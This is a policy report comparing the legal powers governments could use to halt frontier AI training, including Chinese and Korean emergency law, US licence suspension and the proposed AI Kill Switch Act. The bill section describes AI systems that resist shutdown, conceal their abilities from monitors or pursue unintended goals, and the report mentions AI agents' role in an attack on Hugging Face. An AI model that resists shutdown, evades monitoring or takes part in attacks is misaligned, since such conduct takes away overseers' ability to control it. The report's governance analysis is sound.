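The broadest written power is in the National People's Congress's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024). It defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious social harm and requires emergency measures. The four kinds are natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents. The State Council, China's cabinet, directs the response to the most serious emergencies. Officials must file their orders with the standing committee of the people's congress at their level, but they don't need its prior approval.

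The full Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), gives officials different powers for different kinds of event. After an accident, they can ban the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. After a public security incident, they can take control of buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a given area. Using either power would end a training run the same day, whoever owned the chips. Officials can also demand information from any company and requisition its facilities for fair compensation. A company that disobeys faces an order to comply, followed by administrative penalties if the consequences are serious.

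Chinese planners already treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. The national emergency plan of February 2025 (Xinhua, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*) lists cybersecurity and data-security incidents as accidents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the plan also names "artificial intelligence security" incidents. In the same week, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, discussed AI risk alongside disaster prevention, workplace safety and cybersecurity, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI. An AI incident would therefore most naturally count as an accident.

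But the power to suspend business activities applies only after an accident has occurred, and a training run that is going well is not an accident, just as it is not an incident under Australian law. The law also gives local governments some preventive powers. They can issue an alert when an accident is imminent or becoming more likely. At the two highest alert levels, they can close or restrict premises that the emergency could easily harm, and take other precautions that existing laws and regulations provide for. That wording fits a school below a failing dam better than a data centre, which would be the source of the danger. Separately, provincial and city governments must register and inspect hazards that could easily cause a major emergency, and can order the operator to take precautions. They could treat a frontier training run as a hazard and order a pause as the precaution, but this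 power is a weak basis for closing down a whole line of research. The law also tells officials to end emergency measures once they have the threat under control, which would be a problem for a halt meant to last for decades.

A decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would be a firmer basis. The committee usually meets every two months and can pass ordinary laws. On 24 February 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, it banned the eating of wild land animals and the trade that supplied it. The ban was public, applied nationwide, took effect that day and had no end date, and a decision on AI training could do the same.

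### Data, cybersecurity and AI services

China's AI rules provide less power to stop training than its emergency law does, because they regulate services. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Rules on AI that imitates human interaction, in force since July 2026, require providers to limit or stop service if they discover a major security threat. Perez concludes that Chinese regulators built these powers to control information, and that none of them interrupts the system itself. The 2023 measures also exclude research and development that a company has not offered to the public, so they do not cover most training runs.

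China's Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region during a major public security incident. Officials could use this power to disconnect a data centre, but a training run inside one building can continue without the internet. A revision that took effect in January 2026 added AI to the law without creating binding duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. The same issue describes a guide to classifying and handling AI incidents that the standards committee TC260 released in September 2025. Officials would still need a separate legal power to carry out the guide's procedures.

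The Data Security Law of 2021 is a better fit than any of these. It defines data processing to include collecting, storing and using data, and a developer does all three when it trains a model. If the processing may affect national security, the government can review it, and the decision is final. In a related review in July 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China stopped the ride-hailing company Didi from registering new users two days after its shares began trading in New York, and the ban lasted about eighteen months. Regulators would be stretching the law if they used it against a training run because the finished model was dangerous, when the data itself was harmless, but the developer could not appeal.

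### Direction without a published order

Chinese officials may not need to cite any of these laws. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the Cyberspace Administration as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and companies need its approval to offer AI services to the public. It can summon executives and tell them what to do. The regulator had published no order, but news organisations reported in September 2025 that it had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

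A company that resisted would have little chance of success. Chinese law allows suits against specific administrative orders, but a suit does not normally suspend the order. The law also excludes suits over acts of state in national defence and foreign affairs, and officials could argue that an order carrying out a treaty is one.

However, informal direction works best on a few large companies whose executives already deal with the regulator. A university or city government with its own cluster might not receive the message, or might claim it hadn't. The armed forces answer to a different chain of command, and a foreign government would probably worry more about military laboratories than about companies like Alibaba.

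### What another state could verify

The Emergency Response Law requires officials to publish their decisions and orders promptly. The same revision tightened official control over media reporting of emergencies, according to Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024), so outsiders would have few independent accounts to check against the official one. If officials telephone the companies, the duty to publish may never arise. This isn't unique to China, as the US government never published its export letter of June 2026.

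Without the text of the order, a foreign government would have to infer it from its effects. Satellites can detect heat from cooling equipment, and analysts can track chip purchases, model releases and job advertisements. None of this reliably distinguishes training from running existing models, which the draft treaty allows. A company could halt training, serve more customers on the same chips and look just as busy in satellite images. If it instead kept training and served fewer customers, the lack of a new model release might not be noticeable for months.

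Inspectors on site could establish whether training had stopped, but they would need the text of the order to know whether the operator was allowed to restart, which organisations the order binds, what compute threshold applies and who can lift it. If officials quietly relaxed an unpublished order for one weekend, the 100,000-chip cluster in the running example could do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, 17 times the treaty's limit.

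A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring each government to publish its order and give the technical body a signed copy and a list of the organisations that received the order. Inspectors could then ask a data-centre manager to produce the same document. A government could still issue a secret instruction that contradicted the order, but more people would have to know about it.

### South Korea's emergency shutdown

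South Korean law explicitly provides for an "emergency shutdown" of AI. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a person who develops, uses or provides the technology to activate a shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause to refuse.

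Article 60 covers developers as well as service providers, so it comes closer to covering training than China's AI measures do. But it describes shutting down the "operation" of a technology, and a developer could argue that an unfinished model is not yet in operation. The requirement of imminent physical harm is a bigger obstacle. Officials would struggle to meet it if a treaty fixed the date of the halt, but they might meet it if the halt followed a disaster. The second case is realistic, because *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that governments may need an emergency before they are worried enough to consider a halt.

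The system also lacks preparation, because the science minister may recommend that companies build in a shutdown mechanism but cannot use Article 60 to require one. Perez doubts that a power spread across every central agency, with no dedicated organisation behind it, would work in a real emergency. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is clearer because it lets the competent agency itself require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

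South Korea's newer AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds little. Its safety duties cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a level the example run has already passed. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, foreign companies that meet certain thresholds must appoint an agent in the country, so officials could serve an order on that agent. But the minister can order a company only to cease or correct a violation, and only after an investigation, and a careful developer can train a large model without violating the Act. The government also promised to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious national damage, and to impose no fines for at least a year, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The Act does provide for research into how an emergency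 shutdown might work.

South Korea's constitution gives the president a broader power. In a grave economic crisis, a natural disaster, internal turmoil or an external threat, the president can issue financial and economic orders with the force of law, but only if there is no time to wait for the National Assembly to convene. The order lapses if the Assembly then refuses to approve it. President Kim Young-sam used this power in August 1993 to ban bank accounts under false names, and the Constitutional Court upheld his order in 1996.

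An order to stop training could be defended as economic regulation, but the government would have trouble explaining why it could not wait for the Assembly to act. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, a separate emergency power. Legislators met that night and voted to end it within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. The episode makes a future president less likely to use emergency powers. It also suggests that the Assembly could meet quickly enough to pass a short halt law.

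### Japan and Taiwan

Japan has no general power to stop a training run. Its 2025 AI act promotes research and, as Perez notes, contains no power to order a halt. The constitution has no emergency clause either, and the disaster laws were written for floods and earthquakes.

Japan's economic laws give the government more power over chips. The trade ministry licenses exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and in 2023 it added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the controlled list. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 treats semiconductors and cloud software as critical supplies, so the government can subsidise their production and ask companies about their supply chains. It can also vet important equipment in industries such as electricity and telecommunications. These powers would help track new chips under the treaty, but they don't let a minister control what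 a data centre computes.

In the summer of 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan's government ordered large electricity users in Tokyo and the northeast to cut their peak consumption by 15%. Like the Texas law on large users, that power requires an electricity shortage. Japanese companies might well stop training AI if ministers asked them to, as many businesses closed on request early in the pandemic even though they faced no fines for staying open. A foreign developer renting a Japanese data centre would have less reason to comply.

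Taiwan has a stronger emergency power. The president can issue an emergency decree, after a cabinet resolution, to avert imminent danger to the state or the people or to deal with a serious economic crisis. The president must submit the decree to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses if the legislature refuses to ratify it. The last such decree followed the earthquake of September 1999 and ran for six months. A decree could forbid training and order chip factories to report every shipment and admit inspectors, provided the government could show imminent danger. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which the legislature passed in December 2025, only states principles.

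Export law gives Taiwan more lasting control over chips. Companies need licences to export strategic goods, and in 2025 the government added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. However, the licensing rules don't cover chips already installed in data centres in Taiwan.

Taiwan's diplomatic status may be a bigger obstacle than its law. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would probably refuse to let it join the treaty as a state, yet Article VI of the draft depends on monitoring Taiwanese chip factories. Taiwan might have to pass its own law and accept inspectors under a separate arrangement.

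### The Gulf states and the chips they import

Shutting down AI confined to data centres is technically fairly simple, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Ordering a shutdown should also be simple in the Gulf. Between meetings of the emirates' rulers, the UAE's president and cabinet can issue urgent decrees with the force of law, which the rulers must then consider. Saudi Arabia's basic law lets the king take urgent measures when the country is in danger.

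A formal decree may be unnecessary, because the people who would order a halt also control the companies. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs G42, which is building a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi prime minister, chairs Humain, the kingdom's state-owned AI company. Either man could have a data centre stopped with a phone call, but he could restart it just as easily, and the halt would cost his own company money. A developer renting the chips might have a contract claim for the lost computing time, but Saudi administrative courts cannot hear cases about acts of sovereignty.

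The United States has a second source of leverage because the best chips need an American export licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. The department can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. It could also add halt conditions to future licences, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from the day a halt is activated.

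Suppose the foreign half of the example run is in Abu Dhabi. An American order could make the American cloud company stop the run. If a local firm then tried to take over the 50,000 chips, the change of user would count as a "transfer (in-country)" under the export rules, so the Commerce Department could require a licence and refuse it. But the department would have to enforce the refusal from abroad, by threatening penalties, blocking new chips and forbidding American companies to supply repairs and software. A government that defied the halt could keep the existing chips running for some time.

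American licence conditions also give third countries limited assurance. American law generally keeps licence applications and terms confidential, so a Chinese official could not check whether a halt condition existed. If Washington left the agreement, it could waive the condition the same day. The host government needs its own published order for the halt to survive a change of policy in Washington.

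### What would matter to a partner

| Place | Most usable power | Speed | Publicity | Legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Direction by regulators, followed by a Standing Committee decision | Same day for direction | Direction can stay secret; a decision would be public | Very unlikely to succeed |
| South Korea | Shutdown request if harm is imminent; otherwise a new law | Same day for a request | A request need not be public; a law is | Courts could block a weak request |
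| Japan | New law | Weeks or months | Public | Available |
| Taiwan | Emergency decree, followed by a new law | Days | Public | Possible, but the legislature is the main check |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Decree, or instructions to companies the state controls | Same day | Instructions can stay secret | Very unlikely to succeed |

Speed would matter most in places that already host large training runs. Japan could take a month to legislate without much harm if it had no run near the limit, but a month's delay in Abu Dhabi would let 50,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

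If companies can challenge a halt order in court, an American or Korean judge might suspend it, and China would reasonably worry about that before stopping its own companies. But a lawsuit also makes public the order, its legal basis and sometimes the company's conduct. Where no company can contest an order, partner countries lose this source of information, and officials could withdraw the order without anyone outside the government noticing.

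Partners should therefore give more weight to publication and inspection than to how easily a government appears able to give an order. They could sensibly demand that China and the Gulf states instruct companies the same day, give inspectors access within the treaty's 24 hours, and publish a law or decree within weeks. If a government could issue the instructions but kept postponing the law or decree, its partners would have good reason to prepare for the halt to fail.

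## Licences that a regulator can suspend, compared with emergency powers

A government that licenses an activity can stop it by suspending the licence, without declaring an emergency. The United States does not license the training of AI models, but it has for decades suspended permits for nuclear plants, aircraft and drug trials, and in 2010 it tried to suspend a whole line of business at once.

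### From finding to restart

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to warn a licensee in writing and give it a chance to comply before suspending its licence. The agency can skip the warning if the licensee broke the rules wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each have a procedure for urgent cases, and the FDA's is called a clinical hold.

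| Step | Nuclear plant (NRC) | Aircraft or airline certificate (FAA) | Drug trial (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A violation or a potentially hazardous condition | An emergency affecting air safety | An unreasonable and significant risk to patients, or too little information to judge the risk |
| Order | Immediate if safety requires it or the violation was wilful | Immediate | Immediate, even by telephone |
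| Challenge | A hearing, with an early ruling on whether the order applies in the meantime | 48 hours to dispute the emergency before a separate safety board, which rules within five days | Written reasons within 30 days, which the trial's sponsor can answer |
| Restart | When the NRC accepts that the licensee has fixed the problem | When the FAA accepts the repair, inspection or training | When the FDA accepts the sponsor's answer |

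On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. There had been no accident. The owner replaced managers and retrained staff, and the first reactor restarted about two years later.

Each of these findings concerns a problem with a particular plant, aircraft or trial. On the day of activation, the developer in the running example may have broken no rule, and its training run may be going as planned. A regulator with only ordinary suspension powers might therefore have no grounds to order a suspension.

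The Atomic Energy Act has a separate power that comes closer. Under the U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, the NRC may suspend any licence once Congress declares a state of war or national emergency, if the agency judges this necessary for "the common defense and security". The NRC does not have to find a violation or a defect. But a presidential declaration is not enough, and Congress last declared war in 1942. The section provides compensation for damage when officials take back nuclear material or run a plant themselves, but it does not mention compensation for a suspension. A licensing law for AI could copy this structure and allow the regulator to suspend every licence when the halt is activated.

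Such a law would also need rules for restarting. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully explained when operation may resume. A halt can't use the FDA's approach, in which each sponsor fixes its own trial, because no single developer can fix the problem that worried the governments. The governments would have to end the halt together, and the regulator could then check each developer before reinstating its licence.

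### The 2010 drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and oil escaped from the well for almost three months. An appeals court opinion, Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, gives the fullest account of the government's response. President Obama gave Interior Secretary Ken Salazar 30 days to recommend safety measures. On 28 May Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on drilling new deepwater wells. It stopped work at 33 wells where drilling was under way and froze new permit applications. Wells already producing oil could continue, much as a halt would let people keep using existing AI models.

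Salazar relied on the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which lets his department suspend operations that threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. A regulation also allows suspension when operators need to install safety equipment.

The lead plaintiff was a supplier, not a driller. Hornbeck Offshore Services provided vessels to nearly all of the companies drilling the 33 wells, and it sued on 7 June with about 40 other businesses. (Chip makers, landlords and power companies might sue over an AI halt for the same reason.) Fifteen days later the trial judge, Feldman (2010), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, blocked the moratorium. He thought it was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not properly reasoned. He had several objections:

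- Salazar's safety report discussed the dangers of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the moratorium began at 500. Drillers need floating rigs beyond 500 feet, which may explain the choice, but the report never mentioned that depth.
- The report contained no analysis of the rigs at the 33 wells, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion.
- Officials had apparently not considered a narrower measure, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules.
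- The report's summary implied that seven outside engineers had endorsed its recommendations. Five of them said publicly that they opposed a blanket moratorium.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer at an environmental group, thought the comparison supported the government. He said in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed because of a failure, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until investigators found the cause.

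Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order. The appeals court refused to suspend the injunction, and on 12 July Salazar replaced the first moratorium with another of the same scope. The department explained the second moratorium more fully and cited 618 new documents in support. In February 2011 Feldman held the department in contempt for evading his injunction, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). Southwick and one colleague reversed that finding, over a dissent, because the injunction had not forbidden a second moratorium, even an identical one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell* (2013).

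Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October 2010, a few weeks early. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010) lists the conditions for resuming drilling. Each operator's chief executive had to certify that the company complied with the rules, including new ones, and the operator had to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout. Officials also planned to inspect every deepwater operation.

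However, little or no drilling resumed for months. In *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011), Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that applications that once took about two weeks had been waiting four to nine months. He gave officials 30 days to approve or refuse five of them. The Associated Press' *Judge Orders Action on 6 Gulf Drilling Permits* (2011) reports that in May he set the same deadline for six applications, after officials had granted three others. One company had meanwhile sent a rig to French Guiana. An AI licensing law would need to freeze pending applications as well as existing licences, or developers could ask a court to force a decision during the halt.

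### Is it different to suspend everyone?

On 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in less than five months, the FAA did what Guest had described and grounded every such aircraft flown by an American airline or in American airspace. Airlines with perfect safety records had to comply too. The agency cited satellite data and wreckage that suggested similarities between the crashes, and the aircraft all used the same flight-control software. The grounding lasted twenty months. In January 2003 the FDA likewise halted every gene-therapy trial that used retroviruses to insert genes into blood stem cells, after a second child in a French trial developed a leukaemia-like illness.

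A regulator can therefore suspend a whole class of licensees, but it must explain what makes every member of the class dangerous. Salazar's first order failed because it lacked that explanation. His second order probably had a better chance, but he lifted it before any court ruled on it. No court decided Hornbeck's other claim either, which was that the statute did not authorise a six-month ban on all drilling. Southwick remarked that an injunction on that ground would have made it "a very different case".

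An AI regulator would face the same kind of question about its compute threshold. If it chose 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could demand to know why it had not chosen 10²⁵. The regulator would not have to defend the number as an agency decision if Congress wrote it into the statute.

A temporary loss in court would also matter more for AI than it did for oil. Feldman's injunction applied to an active moratorium for only twenty days. During a meeting, officials promised a second order, and an industry lawyer there took this as a sign not to spend money on restarting. An AI developer could resume from a saved copy of its model within hours. In twenty days, the cluster in the running example could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times the draft treaty's limit.

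### Should a halt rest on licences or on emergency powers?

Licensing is attractive because the regulator already knows whom to stop. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies because frontier training depends on large and expensive infrastructure. Under this proposal, developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually might need approval before starting. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and auditors could send a cryptographic challenge to a random chip and infer from a late reply that it was busy. Companies that refused oversight would be unable to accumulate enough advanced chips.

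The licensing system Belfield describes would miss many of the developers covered by MIRI's draft treaty. Its threshold would start at 10²⁶ FLOP and rise over time, while the treaty bans training runs as small as 10²⁴ FLOP. A company planning a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would not need a licence, so the regulator would have nothing to suspend. Belfield also accepts that the approach would be much less convincing if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made huge data centres unnecessary. A licensing system meant to support a halt would need to use the halt's lower threshold from the start, at least for registration.

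Licensing also supplies inspectors who know the sites, but they have to be competent and independent. Most of the Gulf rigs had passed inspection by the Minerals Management Service, yet Feldman acknowledged that this might mean little if the rules were inadequate or the agency was corrupt or incompetent. A foreign government would have the same doubt about an AI regulator that depended on the companies for its expertise. A licence could require the operator to admit foreign inspectors, which could provide some reassurance.

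Another advantage of licences is regular court review. The developer gets written reasons and a hearing, and other states can read the evidence. But a court could also end a halt quickly, as one did when it stopped the drilling moratorium within 25 days. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping an order in force until a hearing and setting a short deadline for the ruling.

Supporters of emergency powers can answer that a government shouldn't build a permanent bureaucracy for a halt that may never happen. Creating an agency could take years, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025; Scher also worked on the draft treaty). Even an existing agency would have to send a major rule to the White House budget office for up to 90 days, take public comments for 30 to 180 days, and then return the rule to the budget office for up to 90 more. This would take seven months to a year if both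 reviews ran their full length. Requests for information from ten or more companies need separate clearance, for which Mark and Scher list steps that take 208 days before the budget office's final review.

The draft treaty's monitoring of chips requires a permanent system whether a state uses licences or emergency powers. A state that relied on emergency powers would save money before activation, but would then have 120 days to find the chips, hire inspectors and write procedures. Emergency powers are faster than licensing only until a licensing system exists. After that, a regulator can impose an immediate suspension as quickly as a president can issue an order, and probably with a clearer legal basis.

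The most serious objection to licensing is that established companies could use it to keep out competitors. They can afford the paperwork, they help to write the tests, and their former employees may run the agency. Belfield replies that a high threshold spares small firms and that compliance would cost little compared with training. This reply is weaker for the treaty's threshold, which would cover much smaller companies. Emergency powers also allow favouritism, since one official can decide whom to restrict. Whichever power the government used, existing developers would keep selling their current models during a halt without facing new competitors. Regulatory capture is a greater danger when the halt ends, because the companies with the best access to officials might get permission to restart first.

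Licensing is a better basis than emergency powers for a halt that lasts years, provided that the licensing system is running before the halt is activated. Until that system is running, a government needs an emergency power or a dormant halt statute to cover the first day of a halt. Even with licensing in place, it still needs a general ban to cover developers who never applied for a licence.

### Does the United States already license AI models?

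Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. An agency could still use a licensing power granted by Congress, but officials cannot cite section 3 as a source of one. Perez notes that the order also does not identify anyone who may halt a model's deployment.

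After OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the June export letter to Anthropic, the administration reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release on 8 July. In early August it completed the voluntary framework but did not publish the text. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to a de facto licensing system, because officials now influence the standards for new models, who gets early access and when the public can use them. The Center objects that Congress never explicitly authorised this, and that a president could secretly favour a company in which he had invested. It accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

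The description is fair for releasing models but not for training them. A developer can train a model for months without asking anyone, and holds no permit that officials could suspend. The early-access agreements that OpenAI and others signed were voluntary. Their government partner is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Mark and Scher describe as non-regulatory. It can test models and set voluntary standards but cannot enforce them.

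### Why licensing needs a statute

A court could strike down a training licence imposed without Congress's authorisation before considering whether it restrains speech, as developers might argue. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license AI models in general. They rely partly on the major questions doctrine and *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). In that case the Supreme Court accepted that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate how power plants performed, but not that it could push the industry from coal to other sources of electricity without clear authorisation. An agency that used a power over, say, medical software to license all frontier training would be stretching its authority in a similar way. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

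Mark and Scher wrote before the tariff ruling of February 2026, which made it less certain that the major questions doctrine would be an obstacle. But the ruling does not create a licensing power, and no existing statute mentions a licence to train AI.

A new law should clearly cover training, though it need not list every measure the regulator might take. It should also state that the regulator can suspend all licences together without finding any licensee at fault, which would settle the question about industry-wide suspension that the drilling case left open. Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt the regulator from the slowest parts of the rulemaking process. The Administrative Procedure Act already exempts rules on foreign affairs functions from public comment, which would help a halt that carries out a treaty. Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause". An appeals court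 accepted a good-cause claim in 2004 for security rules on pilots' certificates, but a trial court later blocked the mask requirement for public transport, partly because health officials had not justified skipping public comment.

### The five tests

If Congress had required both the developer and the cloud company in the running example to hold licences, the regulator could suspend those licences on the day of activation and send inspectors to the American data centre. The law could also forbid the cloud company from hosting the other half of the run abroad, but inspectors there would need the host government's permission.

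| Test | Statutory training licence | De facto system of 2026 | Existing US emergency and defence powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to domestic training | Yes, above the licensing threshold | No, it concerns release | Doubtful for a developer with few foreign links |
| Takes effect within days | Yes, if the system is already running | Only if companies agree to a request | Yes, but with a high risk of an injunction |
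| Binds owners of chips and data centres | Yes, if they need licences too | No | Only with a foreign interest, or if a court accepts a broad reading of the DPA |
| Permits inspection | Yes, including foreign inspectors if the licence requires it | Testing of models by agreement | Records under IEEPA; premises under the DPA, by US officials |
| Can last for years | Yes, if the law allows suspension until the halt ends | Only while the administration wants it and companies cooperate | Yes under IEEPA; only with repeated renewal under the DPA |

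## Bills that would let governments order AI systems shut down

Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain a binding requirement to stop a system. In 2026 lawmakers in Washington and London proposed new shutdown powers. They were thinking mainly of AI systems already in use, but a halt has to stop systems still in training.

### What Perez counted

Perez surveyed laws, international codes, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws against particular outputs, such as deepfakes. He counted a provision if it let an authority order an interruption, made a company carry one out, or required a built-in ability to stop. He did not count cutting off a single user.

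The seven laws are the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures on AI services, South Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. California's, the only American one, concerns labelling. If a licensee alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that licensee's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running everywhere else.

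The count of seven out of forty makes such requirements look scarcer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem, and about a dozen others are codes, standards or company policies that can't legally bind anyone. For a halt, the gaps in the seven matter more than their number. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or how to restart. They also apply to running systems, services and products on the market, while the instruments that mention delaying or withholding development, such as the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are voluntary.

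### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. So a laboratory that has not started selling anything would be exempt, however large its training runs.

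The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside red-teaming or other structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
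- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would then work as follows:

1. The secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and orders action proportionate to the incident. The options include stopping inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), cutting off users and shutting the system down.
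2. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and activity records, and notifies users. Officials check compliance, if necessary by inspecting the site.
3. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
4. The company has 60 days from the order to seek review in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

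Fines, imposed after notice and a hearing, could reach $20 million a day for disobeying an order and $2 million for other violations. The maximum fine is about four times the daily cost of the chips in the running example. That would deter most companies, though perhaps not one that expected the finished model to be worth many billions. The bill has no criminal penalties, but the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order.

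### Why the bill would not carry out a halt

| Clause | What it requires | Problem for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Covered technology | More than $100 million of computing power | The example run would take about 21 days to qualify, by which time it would have used 180 times the draft treaty's limit |
| Covered entity | An operator that offers the system to third parties and has $500 million in revenue from it | An unreleased model has no customers or revenue |
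| Covered incident | One of the four events above | Notice that states have activated a treaty is not one of them |
| Timing | The incident "has occurred" | The secretary cannot act to prevent a first incident |
| Listed actions | Stopping inference, restricting access, shutting down the system | The list does not mention training |
| Recipient | "The covered entity at issue" | A cloud company that only leases chips is not covered, and neither are developers with no incident of their own |

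Government lawyers could find ways around some of these limits. The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, and might try to use that power to include unreleased models. The words "may include" introduce the list of actions, so an order could go beyond it. An order to stop inference would also interrupt reinforcement learning, because that training scores outputs the model generates, but it would not affect pre-training.

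None of this changes the trigger, because the bill gives the secretary no power to redefine a covered incident. Of the four covered incidents, the most promising for a halt is interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, since the text does not require the AI to be the one interfering. If another statute already made a halt order lawful and a company defied it, Homeland Security might be able to add an order of its own. The bill could therefore only reinforce a separate halt law.

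The bill also sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting. A company that has fixed the fault could argue that the order is no longer proportionate, which would make the power a poor basis for a halt lasting years.

### The critics and the sponsors

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a mandated kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He raises free-speech concerns, and Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly because of such concerns, according to the article. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario gives his worry some support, because chatbots often do things their developers did not intend, and an official who disliked a company could call one of those errors a loss of control.

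The sponsors reply that the government already shuts systems down, but under a worse law. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. Lieu wants a clear authority and process, with responses matched to the severity of the incident. The sponsors have the better argument here, because the department's June letter was private and hard to challenge in court, whereas the bill provides for a report to Congress and judicial review. However, the bill would not repeal the export power, so an official could still avoid those safeguards by sending a letter.

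The bill text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face. This makes it less likely that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction" to the attack, as Reason also suggests it might have been.

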